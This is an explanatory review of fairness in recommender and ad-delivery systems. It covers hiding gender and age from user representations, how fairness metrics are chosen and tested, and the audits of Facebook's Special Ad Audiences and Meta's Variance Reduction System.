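| Random | Close to 0.5 | Good, and better with more users | −1, the worst possible |
| Group popularity | About 1 unless tastes mostly overlap | Poor | Poor unless tastes mostly overlap |
| Max Division | About 1 unless tastes mostly overlap | Worst | −1 |

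The random baseline gets the worst Kendall-Tau because it spreads its recommendations over thousands of items, so the 40 it recommends most often to one group differ by chance from the 40 it recommends most often to the other. Its item ratio also suffers because it recommends each item to few people. If 30% of users belong to the smaller group and the system recommends an item to ten random people, the group's share of those ten will differ from 30% by about 11 percentage points on average. With 100 people, the average difference is about 4 points.

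### When two effects cancel out

Leaving past choices out of the lists can also hide a difference. Suppose, as before, that 60% of women and 20% of men have seen the romance. A recommender now puts it near the top for every woman who has not seen it, but for only half of the men who have not. The film then appears in the lists of 40% of women and 40% of men, so it adds nothing to the bias measured by item ratio, and an attacker could not infer a user's gender from whether a list includes it. But among people who have not seen the film, women are twice as likely as men to have it recommended.

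A Recommendation AUC of 0.5 could therefore partly reflect two effects that cancel out. Remaining gender information would push women's favourites towards women, while the removal of past choices would push them towards men. Demographic Ratio AUC is especially prone to this cancellation because the two effects move it in opposite directions. The published results don't show how much cancellation occurred on MovieLens. Vassøy and colleagues raise the related question of whether item ratio would fall steadily as a recommender approached perfect fairness, or reach its lowest point earlier and then rise again.

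One remedy, used by the χ² statistic in Vassøy and colleagues' 2023 study, is to count only people who could still be recommended the romance film. Of the 100 women and 100 men, 40 women and 80 men have yet to see it, so a recommender that ignored gender would give about 27 of its 80 recommendations to women and 53 to men. The actual division of 40 and 40 is clearly different. The popularity baseline, which recommends the film to all 40 women and all 80 men, would match the expected numbers exactly.

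Whether to adjust for past choices when measuring gender differences in recommendations depends on the purpose. A test of whether the recommender treats similar people alike should include the adjustment. A test of whether a shared list could reveal a user's gender should leave it out, because an attacker can exploit the difference whatever caused it.

### How strong the evidence is

The study's main weakness is its list classifiers. On artificial data, Neural AUC stopped falling smoothly once Representation AUC was below about 0.65, while Demographic Ratio AUC still detected differences between the groups. The network received the demographic ratios as an input, so it could in principle have done at least as well. In simplified tests, averaging the ratios would have given an AUC of about 0.6, but the networks often did no better than 0.5 once the researchers added a few irrelevant numbers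 per item and used lists of ten or more items.

Small groups made this worse. Neural AUC became unreliable when the smaller group made up less than about 22.5% of users. The older group in MovieLens is only slightly above that, at 23.6%.

Demographic Ratio AUC is more stable but crude, because a median reflects only the middle of the list. A list of 40 films that women and men like equally can have the same median as one with 19 strongly "female" films, 19 strongly "male" ones and two neutral ones in the middle. If women received the first list and men the second, the measure would show no difference. Vassøy and colleagues recommend trusting whichever method gives the higher average AUC, since a low score may only mean the method failed. By the same reasoning, the lists that scored close to 0.5 on MovieLens may still contain information that neither method detected.

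Other work suggests that better classifiers would find more. Zhang and Liu tried to infer gender from lists of 20 songs on LastFM-1k, a small music dataset. Their best classifier was right for 56.8% of users using only song IDs, and for 64.8% when it also used information from titles and other users' histories. Accuracy with this added information fell to 57.4% when the classifier was trained on the genders of only 10% of users instead of 90%.

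This weakness casts doubt on whether MovieLens lists become neutral at a Representation AUC of 0.6. It matters less for the finding that models with equal Representation AUC produce different lists, because item ratio and Kendall-Tau also showed this without a classifier.

The study also covers only one real dataset, about films, with two categories for each attribute. All its models that hide attributes are autoencoders. VAEAfrl* was too sensitive to its settings to be used in the experiments that varied the artificial data most widely, so VAERel was the only attribute-hiding model in those experiments. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

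In the closest later work, *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied recommenders built on large language models. They gave six open models a fixed history of films, books or games and changed only a stated characteristic, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". They measured how far the model's internal representation moved and how much its ten recommendations changed, with 0 meaning no change on either measure.

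The two were only weakly related. For gender and films, the correlation across users averaged 0.12 over the six models, and in individual tests across all subjects and attributes it ranged from −0.15 to 0.38. The researchers then removed the direction associated with gender from the layers most sensitive to it. This reduced the internal change but made the lists differ more:

| Model and subject | Internal change, before → after | Change in the list, before → after |
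|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.007 → 0.001 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.003 → 0.002 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The intervention may have made the models less stable, so that any small change to the prompt would have altered the list more. The internal measure also differs from Representation AUC, because it records how far a representation moves rather than whether a classifier can predict gender from it. And the model was given the user's gender, whereas the autoencoders had to infer it from behaviour. Lu and colleagues' results therefore support the general point that internal measures are a poor substitute for checking the recommendations, but they don't confirm any of the figures for autoencoders.

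Neither study tested whether hiding an attribute reduces the quality gap. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that researchers commonly define fairness for users by how useful the recommendations are to those users. More similar lists do not necessarily improve fairness by this definition, as in the earlier example of a job site that shows everyone the same list.

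## How fairness metrics are chosen and checked

Before measuring fairness, a researcher has to decide whether the difference between women's and men's choices reflects taste or past disadvantage. Behavioural records can't show which it is, because they contain only what people chose from the options available to them.

### Taste or past disadvantage

The case for keeping differences between men's and women's recommendations is strongest for films. People lose little by trying a film, and nobody loses income by watching more romances than thrillers. If a site evens out the lists, many people get films they like less. The smaller group would probably lose more, because a shared list mostly suits the larger one. And if a site shows a woman fewer romances than she evidently likes because women in general like them, it is still treating her according to her gender.

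The case for removing differences between groups is strongest in job recommendation. The jobs people apply for depend on which vacancies they saw, whom employers have hired before, and which careers seemed open to them. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022) examined job recommendations based on 900,000 anonymised résumés. A classifier could predict gender from the résumés' representations with an AUC of 0.94, and the jobs recommended to women and men differed in pay by €1,680 a year. Part of that gap may reflect preferences for certain kinds of work. But recommendations influence later applications, so a system that reproduces the gap helps to maintain it, whatever its cause.

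Adversarial training lowered the AUC for predicting gender from the user representations to 0.82, so they still revealed a lot about gender. Even this incomplete removal narrowed the wage gap, an outcome that matters to people, without lowering either group's salaries. However, it also made the system worse at identifying suitable industries.

Neither argument accounts for every difference in its field. Studios market films differently to girls and boys, and some differences in career choice might persist under equal treatment. The underlying disagreement is about how much of the difference between women and men would remain if both had been offered the same things for years.

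Vassøy and Langseth point out that a loan applicant benefits from an approval even when the bank should have refused, whereas an unwanted recommendation usually just takes up a place in the list. Job recommendations fall somewhere in between, because a well-paid job that a user had never considered may be worth showing even if nothing in the user's history suggests it.

### A formula for each view

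Someone who distrusts the data can ask for a neutral representation or for recommendation parity. In its strictest form, parity requires that for every item *i*

P(*i* is in the list | woman) = P(*i* is in the list | man)

Recommendation AUC, item ratio and Kendall-Tau all measure departures from this in different ways.

Someone who trusts the data can measure the quality gap instead:

quality gap = average of *S*(*u*) over men − average of *S*(*u*) over women

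where *S*(*u*) is a score for user *u*'s recommendations, such as NDCG. A related goal, equal opportunity, looks only at items that users want:

P(*i* is in the list | woman who wants *i*) = P(*i* is in the list | man who wants *i*)

A system that showed an item to exactly the people who want it would meet this condition, but it would violate parity if 60% of women and 40% of men wanted the item.

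Individual fairness compares people instead of groups, and requires that similar users receive similar treatment. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, express this as

|*S*(*u*) − *S*(*v*)| ≤ *d*(*u*, *v*)

where *d* is the distance between two users' profiles. If two viewing histories are 0.1 apart, the users' scores may differ by at most 0.1.

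This formula needs no gender labels, but someone has to define *d*, which raises the same dispute over whether differences between users reflect taste or disadvantage. A woman and a man who have the same qualifications but have applied for different jobs count as similar if *d* compares qualifications, but as different if it compares past applications.

### Identical lists, wider gap

Parity and the quality gap can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. A film site has 70 men and 30 women as users. Of the men, 63 want to see a thriller and 7 a romance. Of the women, 6 want the thriller and 24 the romance. The site shows both films to everyone, but initially ranks the thriller higher for men and the romance higher for women.

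The site then removes gender so thoroughly that it can no longer tell its users' tastes apart. It puts the thriller first for everyone because 69 of the 100 users want it. As before, NDCG is 1 if the wanted film comes first and 0.63 if it comes second.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Men who see the thriller first | 100% | 100% |
| Women who see the thriller first | 0% | 100% |
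| Men's average NDCG | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Women's average NDCG | 0.926 | 0.705 |
| Quality gap | 0.037 | 0.258 |

The lists are now identical, so parity is perfect, but the quality gap is seven times as large. If the items are films, most people would call this a failure. If they were an engineering job and a nursing job, someone who distrusts the data could argue that the women's NDCG fell only because the metric treats their past choices as their preferences.

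### Eight methods under one protocol

Researchers have usually tested their fairness methods on different data with different metrics. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), Boratto, Fenu and colleagues tried to compare these methods on equal terms. They searched the recent proceedings of nine leading conferences and journals from four publishers for papers on user or consumer fairness in recommenders. They kept papers that proposed a procedure for reducing unfairness to users and excluded purely conceptual work and papers concerned only with item providers.

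This left 15 papers. The researchers looked for each paper's code and emailed the authors if they could not find it. They counted a procedure as reproducible if they obtained a working version that needed only small changes to accept new data and produce recommendations. Eight of the 15 met this standard. Some of the others had only skeleton code.

Of the eight procedures, one removes some users' interactions to balance the training data, another adds fake users, and others adjust the finished scores or lists. Only FairGo, Wu and colleagues' adversarial filtering method, aims to remove the attribute from the representations.

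Boratto and colleagues ran each procedure on the recommenders used in its original paper, with and without the fairness step. They used MovieLens-1M and a Last.fm dataset with 268 users, and divided age into two groups. For each recommender, they measured the quality gap in either NDCG or rating error. They call this "demographic parity", a name that other researchers use for recommendation parity. They also compared the two groups' predicted scores using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS). If 45% of men's predicted ratings but only 40% of women's are below 3.5 stars, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, KS is 0.05.

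The next table shows the number of cases in the published results where the quality gap shrank. Each case is one version of a procedure applied to one recommender.

| Task and data | Gender gap narrowed | Age gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked lists, films | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ranked lists, music | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Predicted ratings, films | 7 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Predicted ratings, music | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

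The procedures usually narrowed the gender gap in ranked lists, though often only slightly. One of the larger reductions on films was from 0.038 to 0.030. In most of the other tests, their failures to narrow the gap outnumbered their successes. The age results for music lists look the worst, but most of those gaps were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 268 users. The count is also slightly unfair to procedures designed for other purposes, some to make predictions independent of gender and two to help groups defined by behaviour, such as less active users.

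Accuracy rarely changed much. Boratto and colleagues conclude that only a few procedures reduced unfairness substantially, and seldom by both measures. Women received less accurate film recommendations than men but more accurate music recommendations, so the smaller group did not always get the worse recommendations.

One of the eight methods, Kamishima and colleagues' 2018 procedure, gave results much like the invented example. It trains matrix factorization to make predicted ratings independent of the attribute. For gender in the film data, one version lowered KS from 0.056 to 0.032, so women's and men's predicted ratings became more alike. But the difference between their typical rating errors rose from 0.029 to 0.046 stars, to women's disadvantage. The music data showed the same pattern for both gender and age. Both measures improved only for age in the film data, where KS fell from 0.084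 to 0.018 and the error difference from 0.039 to 0.031 stars.

For attribute removal, the FairGo results are the most relevant:

| Data and attribute | Overall rating error | Quality gap | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, gender | 0.895 → 0.892 | 0.038 → 0.034 | 0.048 → 0.045 |
| Films, age | 0.895 → 0.908 | 0.040 → 0.044 | 0.070 → 0.074 |
| Music, gender | 1.609 → 1.283 | 0.151 → 0.038 | 0.113 → 0.113 |
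| Music, age | 1.609 → 1.277 | 0.043 → 0.056 | 0.079 → 0.120 |

FairGo hardly changed either measure on the film data. On the music data, the gender gap fell by three quarters, but the overall error fell by a fifth at the same time, and the untreated recommender had been the least accurate of all those tested at predicting ratings. The gap may have narrowed only because the filters improved a badly fitting model. KS for gender did not change, which also suggests that making the two groups more alike was not the cause.

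Boratto and colleagues did not train attackers, so their results don't show how neutral FairGo's representations were in these runs. Because each of the eight procedures ran on its own recommenders, they also could not say which works best.

### Later tests of the quality gap

*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* describes a method that separates gender-related information from the rest of the user representation and uses only the rest to make recommendations. Besides testing whether attacker models could predict gender from the representation, the researchers measured parity and equal opportunity for the top 20 items on MovieLens and Last.fm. The method beat all ten competitors on both metrics. This is some evidence that a more neutral representation can narrow gender gaps in recommendation quality as well as differences in which items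 are recommended. But the comparison favoured the new method, because competitors that needed gender labels had to use rough guesses from clusters of similar users, while the new method used better guesses from language models.

*Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) also used MovieLens-1M to compare ways of reducing gender bias in recommenders built on language models. When the prompts did not mention the user's gender, CFP, an existing method, did worse than the untreated model on both accuracy and fairness, with one fairness score 34% worse. The paper's own method improved both, which suggests that fairness and accuracy need not conflict on this dataset.

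*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed research on reducing bias in systems that learn from users' reactions to earlier recommendations. Researchers measured only performance in 54% of the studies, only fairness in 17%, and both in 29%. Industry studies and live experiments were the most likely to use performance metrics, although live experiments offer the best opportunity to find out what happens when people see different recommendations.

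### Fair to groups, unfair to individuals

A small quality gap between women and men can hide large differences within each group. Suppose two women have NDCGs of 1 and 0, and so do two men. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap is zero, although half of the users received nothing they wanted.

*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens using the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The index is the average difference between two randomly chosen scores, divided by twice the average score. It is 0 if everyone has the same score and close to 1 if one person in a large population has everything. In the example, it is 0 between the two groups and 0.5 between the four individuals.

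The researchers asked four language models to recommend films, artists and job titles. They divided users by three characteristics at once, such as gender, age and occupation for films, and calculated the index both between these groups and between individuals. These are the results for GLM-4-9B, with no personal characteristics in the prompt:

| Data | Number of groups | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
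|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 12 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Music | 29 | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| Jobs | 36 | 0.828 | 0.956 |

For films and music, the system looked fairly equal between groups but very unequal between individuals. Part of the inequality between individuals comes from the test, because NDCG is zero for anyone whose hidden films all miss the top ten. This happened to 62% of the film users, some of whom may have liked what the system recommended. The job results are weak evidence about fairness because the recommendations were so poor. Only about 5% of users received a job title they later applied for, and half of the groups had seven members or fewer, so many groups probably scored zero.

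The Gini index also ignores whether the people with unequal scores resemble each other. The 2026 study by Rampisela and colleagues introduced a measure called Pairwise User unFairness, or PUF, to take this into account:

PUF = average, over all pairs of users, of sim(*u*, *v*) × |*S*(*u*) − *S*(*v*)|

where sim is the similarity of the two users' histories, from 0 to 1. Suppose users A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of only 0.1 to each of them. The same three scores then give very different results depending on who receives the low one:

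| A's score | B's score | C's score | Standard deviation | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the user with unusual tastes gets worse recommendations, which may be hard to avoid. In the second row, two people with nearly the same history get very different results. The standard deviation, a common measure of individual fairness, is the same in both rows. PUF has the opposite weakness, since a system that consistently failed everyone with unusual tastes could still get a good score.

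### Testing the metrics themselves

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* notes that researchers often propose fairness measures without working out which recommendations would produce the best or worst score. Rampisela and colleagues have spent several years checking such measures.

One check is whether two measures agree on which system is fairer. When Rampisela and colleagues compared seven recommenders on MovieLens-10M, a variational autoencoder was the least accurate, with an NDCG of 0.119. It was the fairest of the seven by the standard deviation of users' scores but the least fair by the Gini index. If everyone's score falls by half, the standard deviation also falls by half, but the Gini index stays the same because it divides by the average. Like the standard deviation, PUF does not divide by the average, and two versions of it also ranked the autoencoder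 as the fairest. A recommender that was useless to everyone would get a perfect 0 on both PUF and the standard deviation, while its Gini index would be undefined because the average would be zero.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, list several faults they found in existing measures, including division by zero and best or worst scores that no system could reach. For example, if a site has five films and shows one film to each of three users, it cannot give every film equal exposure. The most equal result is to show three different films once each, which gives a Gini index of 0.4, while showing everyone the same film gives 0.8. On a scale from 0 (most equal) to 1 (least equal), 0.4 looks mediocre, but it is the best possible score here. The researchers correct such measures by rescaling them, so that 0.4 would become 0 and 0.8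 would become 1.

Much of this work concerns fairness to items, meaning how evenly a system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) examines nine measures that combine item fairness with relevance to users in one number. It compares how the measures ranked eight systems on four datasets. The systems were four recommenders, each with and without a step that spreads recommendations more evenly. Three measures mostly followed relevance and four mostly followed fairness, so the two sets tended to rank the systems in opposite orders. The remaining two were inconsistent across datasets.

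The researchers also tested how sensitive the measures were to rank. They scored only the items in places 1 to 5 of each list, then those in places 2 to 6, and so on down to places 5 to 9. As expected, relevance fell and fairness improved further down the list. Measures of relevance or fairness alone changed by up to a hundred times as much as measures that combine the two, in which a loss of relevance can offset a gain in fairness.

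A further test gave 1,000 artificial users the same ten items, which were irrelevant to almost all of them, then replaced these step by step with relevant items that few other users received. Ordinary measures of relevance and fairness moved across their whole range from 0 to 1. Five of the combined measures, for which 0 is the best score, never rose above 0.0015. Their scores therefore indicated that the lists were almost perfectly fair from the start, when both relevance and fairness were as bad as they could be.

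In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to combine fairness and relevance. They use the data to calculate the best fairness that any set of lists could achieve at each level of relevance. These combinations form a Pareto frontier, where improving one goal always worsens the other. The evaluator picks a point on the frontier by deciding how much weight to give fairness, and a system's score is its distance from that point.

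In the paper's example, system A is the fairest, B is the most relevant and C is a compromise. Averaging relevance and fairness ranks A first, with 0.55 against 0.50 for C. Ranking the systems by how close they are to the middle of the frontier puts C first, because its distance is 0.38 and the distance for both A and B is 0.58. The researchers tested this approach on six datasets, with artificial recommendations and with different weights and distance formulas, and found it more robust than the existing combined measures. It depends on separate measures of fairness and relevance, so any faults in those measures affect it too. The researchers have tested it only for fairness to items. Whoever uses it still has to choose the weight, but that choice is visible.

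### Checking without age or gender labels

Measuring parity or a quality gap requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many companies don't collect that information. Measures of fairness between individuals don't require it, so they offer a partial substitute. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues found that the Gini index between individuals and the Gini index between groups ranked the same system as fairest on all three datasets. But no individual measure reliably reproduced the full ranking by any group measure. A company could use an individual measure to help choose between systems, but not to conclude that women and men receive equally good recommendations.

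Another option is to guess the labels. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* uses several copies of Llama-3-8B, an open language model. Each copy plays a person with a different background and guesses a user's gender from the user's film history. A single copy was right for 71.9% of MovieLens-1M users, hardly better than calling everyone a man, while a majority vote was right for 76.4%. Based on the published accuracy and F1 scores, the vote correctly identified about 83% of men but only 59% of women.

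Errors of this size can badly distort a fairness check. With these rates, women would make up only 58% of the users labelled as women, and 16% of those labelled as men. If mislabelled users get recommendations as good as those of others of their gender, the measured quality gap would be 42% of the real one (0.58 − 0.16 = 0.42). A real NDCG gap of 0.10 would be measured as about 0.04. An auditor could correct for this by estimating the error rates from a small sample of users with known genders.

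But the model tends to mislabel women whose histories look like men's, so its errors probably aren't random. Suppose a recommender has an NDCG of 0.6 for everyone whose history looks male and 0.4 for everyone else. The gap between women and men would then be 0.20 with the guessed labels, but only 0.08 with the real ones. The correction would make the estimate even worse.

Inaccurate labels also make the removal methods less effective. When the researchers trained existing methods on labels from clusters of similar users, only 58% of which were correct, most methods barely made gender harder to predict. With matrix factorization, the AUC for predicting gender was 0.716 without a removal method and 0.711 with FairGo, and another method raised it to 0.723. Training on the language models' guesses lowered it to 0.597, with almost no loss of accuracy. But this approach requires a company to infer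 the gender of people who never disclosed it.

A tester can check a recommender built on a language model without labels by changing the gender stated in the prompt and comparing the resulting recommendations, as Lu and colleagues did. But this doesn't test what the model infers from the user's history, so a system could pass this test and still recommend worse films to women.

### What users notice

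A system can score well on a fairness metric without seeming fair to its users. *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (Khan, Herder and colleagues) cites two earlier studies of music recommenders in which making the algorithm fairer did not consistently make users think it was fairer.

Their own study, published in 2026, tested whether information about fairness changes what people choose. They asked 28 residents of the Netherlands to rank 20 well-known songs by personal preference. Twelve of the songs represented women artists, older music, LGBTQ+ themes or songs in languages other than English, and the other eight were mainstream hits. Participants then sorted the songs into these categories themselves, saw their original ranking again with category labels added, and could change it. Twenty-four of the 28 made no changes.

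The sample is small, and participants could keep their ranking without doing anything. The labels described the artists and themes, so the study has little bearing on whether women and men would notice a quality gap between their own recommendations. Some participants rejected the categories altogether, and one found it useless to sort music by who made it. Khan and colleagues suspect that people dislike revising their choices, and recommend showing such information before people make a choice.

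## What happened when advertising audiences were built without protected attributes

In 2019, to settle a lawsuit, Facebook removed age, gender and several other fields from a tool that chooses audiences for housing, job and credit adverts. The original tool stayed in use for other adverts, so outside researchers could run the two side by side. This allowed a rare public test of withholding attributes from a large working system. Facebook removed only the fields themselves, whereas the removal methods described earlier try to erase what users' behaviour reveals about age and gender.

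### Finding people for an advert

A recommender ranks items for a given person, while an advertising system ranks people for a given advert. Both use past behaviour to estimate how well a person and an item match, so both can pick up gender from proxies.

A site can recommend the same film to everyone, but an advertiser's budget pays for a limited number of views, so showing an advert for a flat to more men usually means showing it to fewer women. The advertiser first sets the criteria for who may see the advert, which is called targeting. The platform then auctions each available advertising slot, and these auctions determine which eligible people see the advert, which is called delivery. Someone who misses out at either step can't find the advert by scrolling further down a list, and will probably never know about the flat.

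To use Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool, an advertiser uploads identifying details, such as its customers' email addresses, which Facebook matches to accounts. The tool then builds an audience of people who share "common qualities" with the matched users. The advertiser chooses the audience's size, from 1% to 10% of a country's users.

A simple version of such a tool would average the representations of the people on the source list and rank everyone else by similarity to that average. Choosing only the top of the ranking magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose there are as many women as men, and similarity to a source list of women predicts gender with an AUC of 0.76, as in the earlier example with two overlapping bell curves. The top 1% would be about 95% women, and the top 10% about 87%.

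### Lookalikes without age or gender

The civil rights group National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in March 2018 for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing housing adverts. Under a settlement a year later, the lookalike tool for housing, job and credit adverts could no longer use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, postcode or the "interested in" field. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study, although the last two are proxies for gender. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

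In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook's Special Ad audiences were less skewed than its Lookalike audiences. They built source lists of 10,000 people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's age and gender and, in North Carolina, race. From each list they created one audience of each type, both covering 1% of US users. To measure gender and age skew, they showed both audiences the same advert for Google's search engine and used Facebook's delivery reports. They could run this neutral advert through both tools because Facebook did not check whether adverts declared as housing, job or credit adverts really were.

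The table shows how much of the delivery went to the same group as the source list.

| Everyone on the source list | Lookalike audience | Special Ad audience |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 96% | 91% |
| Men | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Aged 18–24 | 89% | 88% |
| Aged 25–34 | 67% | 63% |
| Aged 35–44 | 55% | 36% |
| Aged 45–54 | 50% | 33% |
| Aged 55–64 | 40% | 31% |
| Aged 65 and over | 66% | 49% |

Removing gender from the inputs raised men's share of deliveries from about 4% to 9% when the source list contained only women, though Sapiezynski and colleagues also report that the Lookalike audience, which was built with gender, was over 97% women. They describe the new audiences as almost as biased by age as the old ones. That is fair for the youngest groups, but when the source list contained people aged 35 to 54, the share of deliveries to the matching age band fell by about a third. The average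 age changed less because many of the other deliveries went to people in neighbouring bands.

These figures reflect delivery as well as targeting. For a Lookalike audience built from equal numbers of women and men, about 70% of deliveries went to men, which the researchers attribute to the advertising market or to Facebook's delivery system. The effect was stronger for age. When 80% of the source list was 65 or over and the rest were 18 to 24, the younger group still received 70% of deliveries from the Lookalike audience and 65% from the Special Ad audience. The comparison between the tools is more reliable than any single figure because the same advert went through the same delivery system for both.

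Facebook did not report the race of the people an advert reached, so the researchers uploaded lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters and used Facebook's estimates of daily reach to estimate how much of each list fell inside an audience. In one example, the list of white voters had an estimated reach of 81,000. Excluding it from a Lookalike audience lowered that audience's reach from 397,000 to 360,000. The audience therefore included about 37,000 of the 81,000, or 46%.

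| Source list | Audience | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test the Special Ad audiences were, if anything, more skewed. Black voters were 5.1 times as likely as white voters to be in the Special Ad audience built from Black voters, compared with 3.8 times for the Lookalike audience. But when the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller in the Special Ad audiences. The evidence on race is weaker than that on gender and age, because most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race was unknown.

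To imitate an employer looking for people like its existing staff, the researchers generated every possible email address at Facebook's own domain, @fb.com, with two to five letters before the @. Facebook matched 11,000 of the roughly 12.4 million addresses to accounts. When a job advert was shown to the Special Ad audience built from these accounts, men received 88% of deliveries and men aged 25 to 34 received 48%. For an audience built from random US phone numbers, the figures were 54% and 15%. Because the tool had no access to gender, an employer could easily have assumed that it would not reproduce the make-up of the employer's workforce.

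Even a balanced audience would not have prevented skewed delivery. The researchers ran adverts for different kinds of job to the audience built from random phone numbers. The people shown adverts for supermarket jobs were 72% women, and those shown adverts for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men, almost all of them under 35. The target audience was the same each time, so the difference arose in delivery.

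### Correcting delivery

The US Justice Department's lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, also covered how adverts were delivered. The department filed it in June 2022, alleging that Meta's housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* page, the settlement ended the use of Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts and imposed a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see an advert with those who could have seen it and corrects the difference.

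Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system, which they built at Meta. The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advert on Meta's platforms. A group's eligible share is its share of all the adverts these people saw over the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more. Its delivered share is its share of the views of the advert in question. The gap, which Meta calls variance (unrelated to the statistical term), is

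variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|, over all groups

Here is an invented housing advert:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Other | 15% | 13% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, 12%. For the two distributions to match, 12% of views would have to move from white users to the other groups. The variance measures a form of recommendation parity for a single advert, among only the people the advertiser was willing to reach.

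VRS changes delivery by changing the advert's bid in each auction:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

An advert with a bid of 2.0 and a quality score of 0.5 has a total of 2.5 and loses to a rival with 2.8. Multiplying the bid by 1.2 raises the total to 2.9, so the advert wins. Meta set the upward multiplier high enough to lift a housing advert to the top of about 40% of past auctions. In the version that can also lower bids, Meta set the downward multiplier low enough to push the advert to the bottom of about 85% of them.

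The system uses one trained controller for gender and another for race, and raises the bid only if both outputs favour it. Each controller receives a representation of the user and an indication of which groups the advert is currently under-serving. In training, each view by an under-served group brought a reward, and each view by an over-served group brought a penalty. To protect individual users' privacy, the controller received only a noisy total of these rewards and penalties for each batch of views.

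The controllers never receive an individual's gender or race, and Meta excluded inputs containing or derived from protected attributes when it trained the user representation. But the correction works only if the representation still carries information about those attributes. Suppose an advert is shown to too few women. The shortfall is the same whichever user an auction is for, so the controller can favour women only if their representations differ from men's. With a perfectly neutral representation, it would raise the bid equally often for women and men, and could not systematically close the gap. VRS therefore depends on the information that adversarial training and similar methods are designed to remove.

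Measuring the gap also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Users report their own gender, but Meta stores neither self-reported nor inferred race, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta instead estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data on surnames and places of residence to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability reaches 50%. Errors in these labels can distort the measured gap, as with the guessed genders in the previous section.

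In a two-week live trial, Timmaraju and colleagues found that VRS cut the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. The version that could only raise bids cut it by 54% for gender and 30% for estimated race.

### Targets met, at a cost

The settlement sets targets for how many housing adverts must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks the results every four months. These are its figures for May to August 2024, for adverts with more than 1,000 views:

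| Attribute and limit on variance | Required share of adverts | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for adverts with at least 300 views. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both used totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse did not have individual records, so it tested Meta's sampling and privacy noise on artificial data.

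Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) using only the tools and delivery reports that Meta gives any advertiser. They bought 36 pairs of adverts, spending $20 on each advert over 24 hours, and declared one advert in each pair as housing to switch VRS on. The adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. In all 18 tests on race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. In 15 of the 18 tests on gender, variance was already below 5% without VRS, so there was less to correct.

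Meta doesn't disclose the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with VRS. This can make VRS look better than it is, because adverts tend to lie close to their own average. The effect was probably small, because the estimate of 42% Black and 58% white was almost the same as the 43% and 57% they found by checking how many people on their lists Facebook could match to accounts.

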